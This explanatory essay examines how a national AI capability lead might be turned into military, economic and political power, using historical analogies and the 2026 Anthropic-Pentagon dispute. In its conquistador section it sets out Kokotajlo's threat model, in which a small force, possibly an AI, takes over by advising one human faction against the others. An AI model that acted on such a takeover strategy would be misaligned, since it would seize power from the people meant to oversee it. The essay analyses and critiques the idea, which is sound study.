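# Converting an AI capability lead into military, economic and political power

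## What an AI lead is and what it must be turned into

A capability lead in artificial intelligence is the time, usually counted in months, by which one developer's or state's best AI is ahead of a rival's. If a Chinese company releases a model in June that matches an American model from the previous December, the American side led by about six months. Governments and AI companies care about such leads because they expect advanced AI to matter for war, economic growth and influence over other countries. Some writers expect that the first state with a sufficiently advanced system will dominate all the others.

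An AI model is a very large file of numbers running in a data centre, and someone has to turn what it can do into power. That power can be military (the ability to defeat or threaten an opponent's forces), economic (output, wealth and a hold over customers who cannot easily buy elsewhere) or political (the ability to get governments and populations to do what one wants). The conversion lag is the time between having an AI capability and having the usable power it makes possible.

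### How large the lead is

The AI lead that gets the most attention is that of American frontier models, the most capable at a given time, over Chinese ones. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published that July, found that this Chinese model from June performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. On hacking tasks it performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February 2026, a gap of four months. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, while *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single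 lab* (Gul, 2026) described an ongoing debate over whether to measure the gap in weeks or months.

Part of the spread arises because companies release models in jumps, weeks or months apart. Two models rarely have the same score, so analysts can't simply compare the release dates of equally capable models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, describes two alternatives. An analyst can compare the trailing model with the nearest leading model above or below it, which makes the gap look too short or too long respectively, or can fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines, which scaling01 prefers. The research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, in data that ran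 to about the end of 2025.

The apparent size of a lead also depends on how it is measured. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). But a small difference in score can take months to make up, and on easy tests the scores bunch together near the top. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 on graduate-level science questions, against 92.9 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When the two models had to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, the scores were 41.7 and 80.1 respectively.

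The size of a country's AI lead also varies by capability. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in browser software, and it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The second result is the relevant one for a government that wants to break into foreign networks.

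### From a model to a political result

Suppose a company trains a model that is far better than any other at designing cheap military drones. The company has this capability but the state does not, so the state needs access through a contract, a law or an order that puts the model to work on the defence ministry's problems. The next step is deployment, which means putting AI to work at scale in an economy, a government or a military. Engineers test the designs, factories retool, and officers work out how units should fight with the new machines. The state has usable power once it has drones in stock and crews who can fly them, and militaries have often needed years to get that far. The political result the state wanted, such as a neighbour giving up a claim or a war ending on acceptable terms, is still further off.

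The conversion can fail at any point on this path. Good test scores do not guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them were at the top of its capability index. At the end of the path, victory in battle may not bring the result the victor fought for. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) points out that the United States did not lack military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq, but still could not establish its preferred form of government in either country.

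A state whose models are behind can also put more effort into the later steps. Kyle Chan told a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind America's. He said Beijing's policymakers are using national programmes to push AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices, rather than trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people do.

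How long conversion takes depends on the kind of power. A cyber operation needs access to the model, some skilled staff and a way into the target, but no factory. Economic growth needs many firms to change how they work. A new weapon needs materials, production lines, testing and training, and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest.

### The conversion condition

A lead yields power only if conversion finishes before rivals match the capability or find a counter to it. The leader is safest when the conversion lag is shorter than the lead, because it then has usable power before the rival has even a comparable model. If the lag is longer, the rival gets such a model while the leader is still building, and can start converting too. The advantage then goes to whichever side converts faster, which may not be the side that led in AI.

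Faster AI research makes a lead larger but doesn't necessarily give the leader more time to use it. If AI takes over most AI research and progress becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old rate. A rival that can't copy the leader would need five years to catch up to that point at the old pace, but only six months if its own research had sped up equally. A factory that takes two years to build would still take two years, unless AI also sped up construction.

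The table follows such a case from the month the leader gets a new weapon design. The rival reaches the same design six months later, and each side starts building its factory as soon as it has the design. All the numbers are invented.

| Leader's building time | Rival's building time | Leader's factory opens | Rival's factory opens | Leader alone for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 24 months | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
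| 24 months | 18 months | month 24 | month 24 | 0 months |
| 4 months | 24 months | month 4 | month 30 | 26 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | month 4 | month 10 | 6 months |

In the second row, the rival is better at building, and the lead is gone by the time any weapon exists. In the first and last rows, only the leader has the weapon for six months, but the last row is better for the leader. With two-year factories, the rival has an equally good model for 18 months before the leader's first weapon is built, which gives it a long time to prepare a defence. With four-month factories, the leader has the weapon before the rival has the design. In either case, the six months are worth something only if the leader can use the weapon, or threaten to, before they run out.

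Rivals may counter an AI capability sooner than they can match it, because a counter need not involve comparable AI. Weisiger notes that both armies in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming equipment and plain netting.

Both sides try to change the length of the lead. The trailing side can shorten it by copying, theft or independent discovery, and the leader can try to lengthen it by holding the other side back, as the United States is trying to do by restricting advanced chips. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources say that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

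### Decisive advantage, coercion and deterrence

The most extreme thing that a lead might become has a name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state has one when its advantages, technological and other, are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the definition that Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes from the book. This is a far higher bar than being the strongest country, or even being sure to win a war at heavy cost. (A decisive economic advantage, a term from the research institute RAND, is something else again: a leader's economic gap that keeps widening because AI, its use and investment feed one another.)

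Mateusz separates two claims that people who want to race for a decisive strategic advantage tend to conflate. The first is that AI capable of giving a superpower this advantage is possible in principle. The second is that the United States could build it from where things stand now, and soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz doubts the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first, and also considers what a smaller advantage would bring, such as more bargaining power, though the leader would still have to compromise.

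Short of world domination, states mostly get their way by bargaining and by threats. Coercion means threatening another state with harm to make it act or refrain from acting. A government might, for example, threaten to disable a rival's electricity grid unless it shuts down certain data centres. This works only if the rival believes that the threat is real and that complying will spare it, because a state that expects to be harmed either way has no reason to give in.

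Deterrence is a form of coercion in which one state persuades another not to attack, or not to take some other step, by making it expect more harm than gain from doing so. Strong defences can also deter an attacker if they convince it that it would fail. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of deterrence. A country with second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return, can deter a much stronger opponent. Weisiger expects this to remain true if the opponent has AGI.

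### Two views of a lead of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI, which makes progress accelerate rapidly. Aschenbrenner argues that a few months could then separate AI of roughly human level from AI well above it.

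His account of conversion starts from there and includes superhuman hacking, drones by the billion and possibly an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating pace. He argues that militaries without superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) would be hopelessly behind within "a matter of years", and he thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. The months in his claim therefore refer to the length of the lead, and he allows years for the military consequences. In his account, the United States would also offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clearly going to win. It would leave their affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits, and they would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

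Amadori and colleagues call this family of views the dominance doctrine. Its central premise is that once AI systems do most of the research, the gap between first and second can only grow, so a small lead at the right moment becomes impossible to close. Another premise is that the winner keeps control of what it has built, which many people who expect equally fast progress do not believe.

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, holds that first-mover gains in war are smaller than they look. He accepts that AGI would help the military that had it, though he says he cannot judge how soon anyone will build it. AGI could make better or faster decisions, but he sees limits to both. Opponents in war make themselves hard to predict, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940 succeeded, but it could have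 ended with the attacking army surrounded. AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. The advantage of speed is limited because each side first targets whatever gives the other an edge, and modern firepower is so heavy that no system lasts long near the front. An army that relied on AGI would need a constant supply of new machines and could fight only as well as that supply allowed.

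He still expects armies unprepared for modern battle to fall further behind, and well-supplied defenders with advanced AI to be even harder to dislodge than they are today. But he argues that if leaders shared his view of the first-mover gains, they would have little reason to develop AGI in secret, rush its development, or attack a rival that was about to get it.

Aschenbrenner considers a contest between a state with superintelligence, perhaps backed by robot industry, and states that have neither, while Weisiger mostly considers a modern army with AGI facing another that is competent, well armed and quick to adapt. In Weisiger's case, the army with AGI still has to wait for its factories.

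## What past technology leads won

States have been years ahead of their rivals in a military technology before. The table compares five such leads.

| Lead | How far ahead | Time to convert it | Rivals' response | What the leader gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain in Mexico and Peru, 1519–1533 | Large but disputed: steel, horses, guns, ocean-going ships | One to two years each | Fierce resistance, weakened by epidemics and civil war | Two empires |
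| Portugal in the Indian Ocean, 1507–1515 | Modest: ships and naval guns | About a century of voyages and fort-building beforehand | Some ports fell, others held out | Key ports and part of the trade |
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | About three years over Germany | 14 months for the first ship | Built the same kind of ship | Britain kept the largest fleet, at great expense |
| US nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Four years | Four to five years | Spying, a crash programme, hard bargaining | Little that historians can point to with confidence |
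| US precision strike, 1991 and 2003 | Decades over Iraq | More than 20 years | Dispersal, decoys, missiles of their own | Quick victories on the battlefield |

### Conquests by small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men and took the capital, Cuzco, a year later. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

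The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats the three men as precedents for a takeover by a small force, possibly an AI system. He argues that such a force could take over the world without being stronger than the rest of it combined. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and little help from home. Their equipment was better, but men in steel armour still died and gunpowder was scarce. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left.

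He thinks the conquerors also won through strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for a hundred years, while their opponents had never faced anything similar. An AI with a comparable advantage in these skills might not need new weapons. It could advise one human faction against the others and end up in charge.

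Critics answered that disease was the main reason for the Spanish victories in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that the Aztecs would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish even after losing nine tenths of their people. But a society that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command, which would reduce its power by much more than nine tenths. Before reading several history books, Kokotajlo wrote down his forecasts in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. One was that disease had mattered in Peru mostly by reducing the number of native troops and starting a civil war. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

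Local allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a small force won. About 98% of the army Cortés led against the Aztecs was native, so the force that took Tenochtitlan was large. Kokotajlo counts this as support for his argument, because Cortés recruited those allies through diplomacy. But the allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and Cortés could not have used the same diplomacy on a united opponent. It is also hard to know how cunning the conquerors were, because much of the evidence comes from their own letters and memoirs. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish sources recast the conquest as a just war and treated the native population as childlike.

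Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking his cases. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a third such story from about the same time, and found Afonso when he looked. Three conquests like these by men from one corner of Europe do seem like more than luck, but he was searching for successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade route open. The cases show that a small force can sometimes win an empire, especially a divided one, but they don't show how often this happens.

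### *Dreadnought*

The Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns, while older battleships had four, and its new turbine engines made it faster than any of them. It also made the older battleships less valuable, and Britain had more of those than any other country.

The *Dreadnought* design gave Britain a lead of about three years. Japan and the United States had both planned ships with only heavy guns before *Dreadnought* was finished, and Germany redesigned its battleships and had its first comparable one in service by late 1909. Britain still had more of the new ships than Germany when war came in 1914, but only because it had the shipyards and money to keep building them quickly.

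### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Harry Truman expected the bomb to bring a great geopolitical advantage but did not foresee how vehemently the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, would react. Jacob Battle (2026) recounts in *Atomic Cowboys* that in September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister to stop stalling, or Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket.

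The United States had few atomic bombs just after the war. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. Soon after Hiroshima, the air force had asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. Many of the bombs were only sets of parts. A trained team needed two days to assemble one, and the wartime teams had gone back to civilian life. The army formed its first new assembly unit in August 1947.

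Hardly anyone knew these numbers. Truman was shocked when he learned how small the stockpile was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (reproduced in part in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The war planners didn't know either, and their 1947 plan, Broiler, assumed a stockpile of at least 100 bombs. It called for dropping 34 of them on 24 Soviet cities and repeating the attack if necessary.

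Bombers were also scarce, because only specially modified B-29s could carry the weapon. There were 27 of these in 1946, according to USAF-SIG's *History of Strategic Air Command*, and 22 in 1947, according to Battle. At the start of 1948 there were 32 in working order but only six fully qualified crews. Before an attack, just collecting the bombs and moving everything to forward bases would have taken five or six days. Some targets were too far away for the crews to fly back.

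The bombers might not have hit much either. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the US bomber force, Strategic Air Command, ordered a mock night attack on an air base near Dayton, Ohio. In 303 simulated bomb runs, crews missed by an average of about three kilometres, enough to leave the base unharmed. By that month the command had more than 120 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs, according to Weapons and Warfare, so it was acquiring aircraft faster than its crews were learning to use them.

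The delay was partly a choice. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) dates the decision to create a strong atomic strike force to the end of 1947, more than two years into the monopoly. Tight budgets then held the force back until the Korean War began in 1950. Truman wanted a small defence budget and feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviets.

Even a well-executed attack might not have won a war. In May 1949 the Harmon Report, a military study of an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities, estimated that the bombing would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but have little effect on the population's will to fight, and could strengthen it. Battle counts 175 Soviet ground divisions in 1948, plus 75 from eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 European and American ones. The American plans of 1947 and 1948 called for giving up most of western Europe at the start of a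 war.

### The debate over preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the country's atomic lead before it disappeared by waging preventive war, which means attacking a rival that is expected to become dangerous later. Gentile found in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) that the idea became widespread among military planners, although few voiced it openly because Americans were not supposed to strike first. In December 1947 a board evaluating atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged the country to redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the board's report to Truman with those paragraphs marked for his attention and did not try to discredit them.

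General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off was defensive. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended in an interview that the United States attack the Soviet Union, and the air force's chief of staff removed him from his post. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for acting quickly, which was that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater than it was then.

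Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile attributes this to the ideal of not striking first and to uncertainty about what would justify an attack, such as whether a Soviet bomb would be enough. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". A more practical obstacle may also have been the small number of American bombs. The United States had nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, when the Soviets could not have answered in kind. It had 299 by the time Matthews and Anderson made their public appeals, but the Soviets had tested their own bomb a year earlier.

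### What Stalin did

Stalin expected atomic threats and acted as though they would not work. Soviet negotiators took a hard line on Berlin and eastern Europe, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of work by the historian David Holloway. They knew how few bombs the United States had because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the bomb programme who spied for the Soviet Union, had supplied roughly accurate figures. In Holloway's account, the Soviet Union aimed to break the American monopoly and, until then, to stop the United States from benefiting politically from it.

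Soviet pressure in Europe mostly worked despite the American monopoly on atomic bombs. Communists took full control in eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviets cut the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a signal in July, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal kept the city going until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

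The American nuclear monopoly may have made Stalin more careful. Before 1948 he avoided direct challenges to the United States outside his own sphere, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes of the Berlin airlift. But the Soviet Union was also exhausted after the war and had other reasons to avoid a new one, so it is hard to say how much of his caution was due to the bomb.

Historians give different reasons why the nuclear monopoly did not bring the United States more influence. Battle calls America's atomic capability before 1950 a paper tiger and stresses the lack of bombs, aircraft, target intelligence and agreed plans. Holloway points out that Washington never had a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. In Gentile's account, the planners saw it mainly as a better way to destroy factories once a war had started. Events in 1956 suggest that a bigger stockpile alone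 would not have been enough. The United States had 3,692 nuclear weapons that year but did not stop Soviet troops from crushing the Hungarian uprising. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviets also had nuclear weapons by then.

### Precision strike

American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, in Vietnam. In the 1991 Gulf War, fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used were guided, and in the 2003 invasion of Iraq about two thirds were. The fighting in 1991 lasted six weeks, with only 100 hours of ground war, and in 2003 American troops were in Baghdad within three. (The occupation went far worse.)

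Iraq was an easy test of the new weapons used in 1991. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that they had been so effective because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. Better opponents adapted to such weapons. Serbian forces used decoys and hid their vehicles from NATO aircraft in 1999, and China, which had studied the 1991 war closely, built precise missiles that could reach American bases and ships.

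### Whether gradual progress can still give a decisive lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, also argues from the industrial era, when the leading powers were much closer together in technology. He assumes that AI progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times as fast, with many projects advancing at once. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier, and gives the example of the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as those 30 years, and if it is a hundred times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough. A project could keep such a lead by hiding its own discoveries while using everyone else's. He put the chance that a single project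 would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

He later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he said he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and its rival finds ten ideas a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If general progress speeds up so that the rival finds 100 a year, the same 30-idea lead lasts less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 300 secret ideas, which is hard if most progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use.

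Kokotajlo still thinks that faster progress shortens the lead a state or company needs to become dominant. But if its actual lead shortens at the same rate, it is no closer to dominance than before. He thinks this problem could be avoided if research is very concentrated, and suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant work at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to become dominant.

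The example also assumes that the Germany of 1939 arrives in 1910 with its tanks and aircraft already built and its crews trained. A country with only the blueprints in 1910 would have needed years to build that army, and its neighbours would have noticed.

### Why some leads last

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how far an organisation must change to use it. If both demands are low, rivals copy quickly and the first mover gains little. A high price keeps out poorer states. If armed forces have to reorganise, retrain and promote different people, even rich rivals may fail, and the leader can stay ahead for a long time. Aircraft carriers are his clearest case because they require both the money and a navy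 that has learned to fight from the air.

*Dreadnought* was expensive, but a navy that already had battleships could use one without changing much, so Germany followed within three years. The atomic bomb cost even more, but Stalin paid for a Soviet one. Precision strike needed satellites, trained crews, intelligence staff and commanders who could work together, which helps to explain why the American lead lasted longer. The leader also needs the right organisation to use a new technology, and in 1945 the United States had the bomb but not an organisation able to use it on a large scale.

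In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, that improve many kinds of work. He argues that the countries that gained most from them were those that spread them through their own economies, which were not always those that invented them or led the newest industries. Ding calls this diffusion, although it is closer to deployment than to the spread of a technology to rivals. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, in a process that took decades, even though Germany led in chemicals. It did so partly because American schools and colleges trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use.

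With Allan Dafoe, Ding has applied the same reasoning to armies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites their work for the view that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones. If so, the years of the US nuclear monopoly are a better guide to the effects of an AI lead than the Spanish conquest of Tenochtitlan.

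### What carries over to AI

Where AI's contribution is a better weapon, building factories and training units still takes time, as preparing bombers and assembly teams did for the atomic bomb. A rival with good spies can count those factories and units. Political conditions also matter. Cortés got most of his army from the Aztecs' enemies, and a state with better AI would probably also gain more against a divided opponent than against a united one.

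But AI may be able to help train crews, find targets and design the next bomber, none of which the atomic bomb could do. That would shorten AI's own conversion lag in a way that no technology in the table could. Some uses of AI, such as hacking, need very little construction, so the long delays of the 1940s are a poor guide to them.

AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Fuchs gave the Soviets valuable information about the bomb, but they still needed years to find uranium and build reactors. A state that steals a finished AI model needs only enough suitable computers to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model.

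They also doubt that being one step ahead in AI would be decisive. An AI might dominate opponents whose systems are 15 levels behind it but not those one level behind. The Spanish in America had a large lead, with steel and horses against people who had neither. *Dreadnought*'s designers had a small one, and as far as anyone can measure, American AI companies today do too.

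## Getting a company's model into a state's hands

The US government built the atomic bomb and owned it from the start, but private companies build the leading AI models, so a government that wants to use one usually needs the company's cooperation. Anthropic's Claude models account for part of the American lead over China, yet the US military spent much of 2026 removing them from its systems.

### From the laboratory to the user

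Officials first have to find out what models the companies have. Leading AI companies keep models stronger than any they sell, and outsiders know about these mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

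The government then needs a contract. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law and buying procedures, which Bowne considers among the biggest obstacles. They preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work went on.

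For secret work the company also needs a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months to get. The company's model then has to run on computers inside the government's classified networks. In late 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a defence software company, to offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud, according to Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026). The number of chips in secure data centres limits how many people can use a large model at once, however many chips the company has elsewhere.

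Before each new Claude model went into use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security and behaviour. They gave it prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with people's. They must repeat these tests for each release because Anthropic can't update a model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported that government lawyers have argued AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware.

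Finally, someone has to connect the model to the government's data and teach officials to use it. Without that data, a model can answer general questions but not ones about current enemy positions. Claude, for example, worked inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps with targeting and planning.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy meant to speed this up. It set out seven leading projects, from drone swarms to AI agents for office work, and a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not add their own restrictions.

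One of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots on unclassified systems. The public evidence on its results is mostly anecdotal. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, spoke to officials who had used it. One had told team members not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not read this official's inbox, and its users could not build agents or connect it to other software. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a government can have good models on its network and still be far from making full use of them.

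### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding on each attack. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had no technical way to enforce these terms.

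When Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. The argument was mostly about who should decide which uses to allow. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose but still wanted the right to every lawful use, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

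The dispute became worse after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, wrote that the question had made officials doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

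On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though agencies that depended on them had up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. A day later Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to an agreement, but they never reached one.

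The military could not stop using Claude at once. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that US forces used it in the war with Iran after the ban. On 5 March the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In mid-March its chief AI officer said that even starting to replace them would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 10 September, just after the deadline, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Michael, who told reporters that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

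Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

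The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case about a broader law from 2018. The majority held that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the user wants, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic may have noble intentions, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). She thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly stated its restrictions.

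The courts also differed over how much Claude's built-in restrictions mattered. The appeals court noted that the restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

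On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until a court decides otherwise, Anthropic remains barred from Pentagon work, including work through contractors, although Lin's ruling removed the much wider ban that Trump and Hegseth had announced.

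### How much of a lead these steps use up

Some of the steps have known durations, mostly from Anthropic's case.

| Step | Time | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting a Top Secret clearance | 18 months | Once per company |
| Negotiating terms for GenAI.mil | Autumn 2025 to March 2026, without agreement | For each new agreement |
| Putting a newly released model into use | 30 days (the Pentagon's target) | For each model |
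| Moving 90% of classified work to other suppliers | About six months | For each change of supplier |

These times can overlap, because a company can negotiate while it waits for clearance, and a government in a hurry could shorten some steps. Still, estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from about four to nine months, so an 18-month clearance could outlast the lead. If a company already has clearance and a working contract, its next model needs only testing and installation. A government can therefore use a lead much sooner if the leading company is an established supplier than if it is a newcomer.

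### What other companies accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic, according to Fortune. Earlier that day Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the business to OpenAI.

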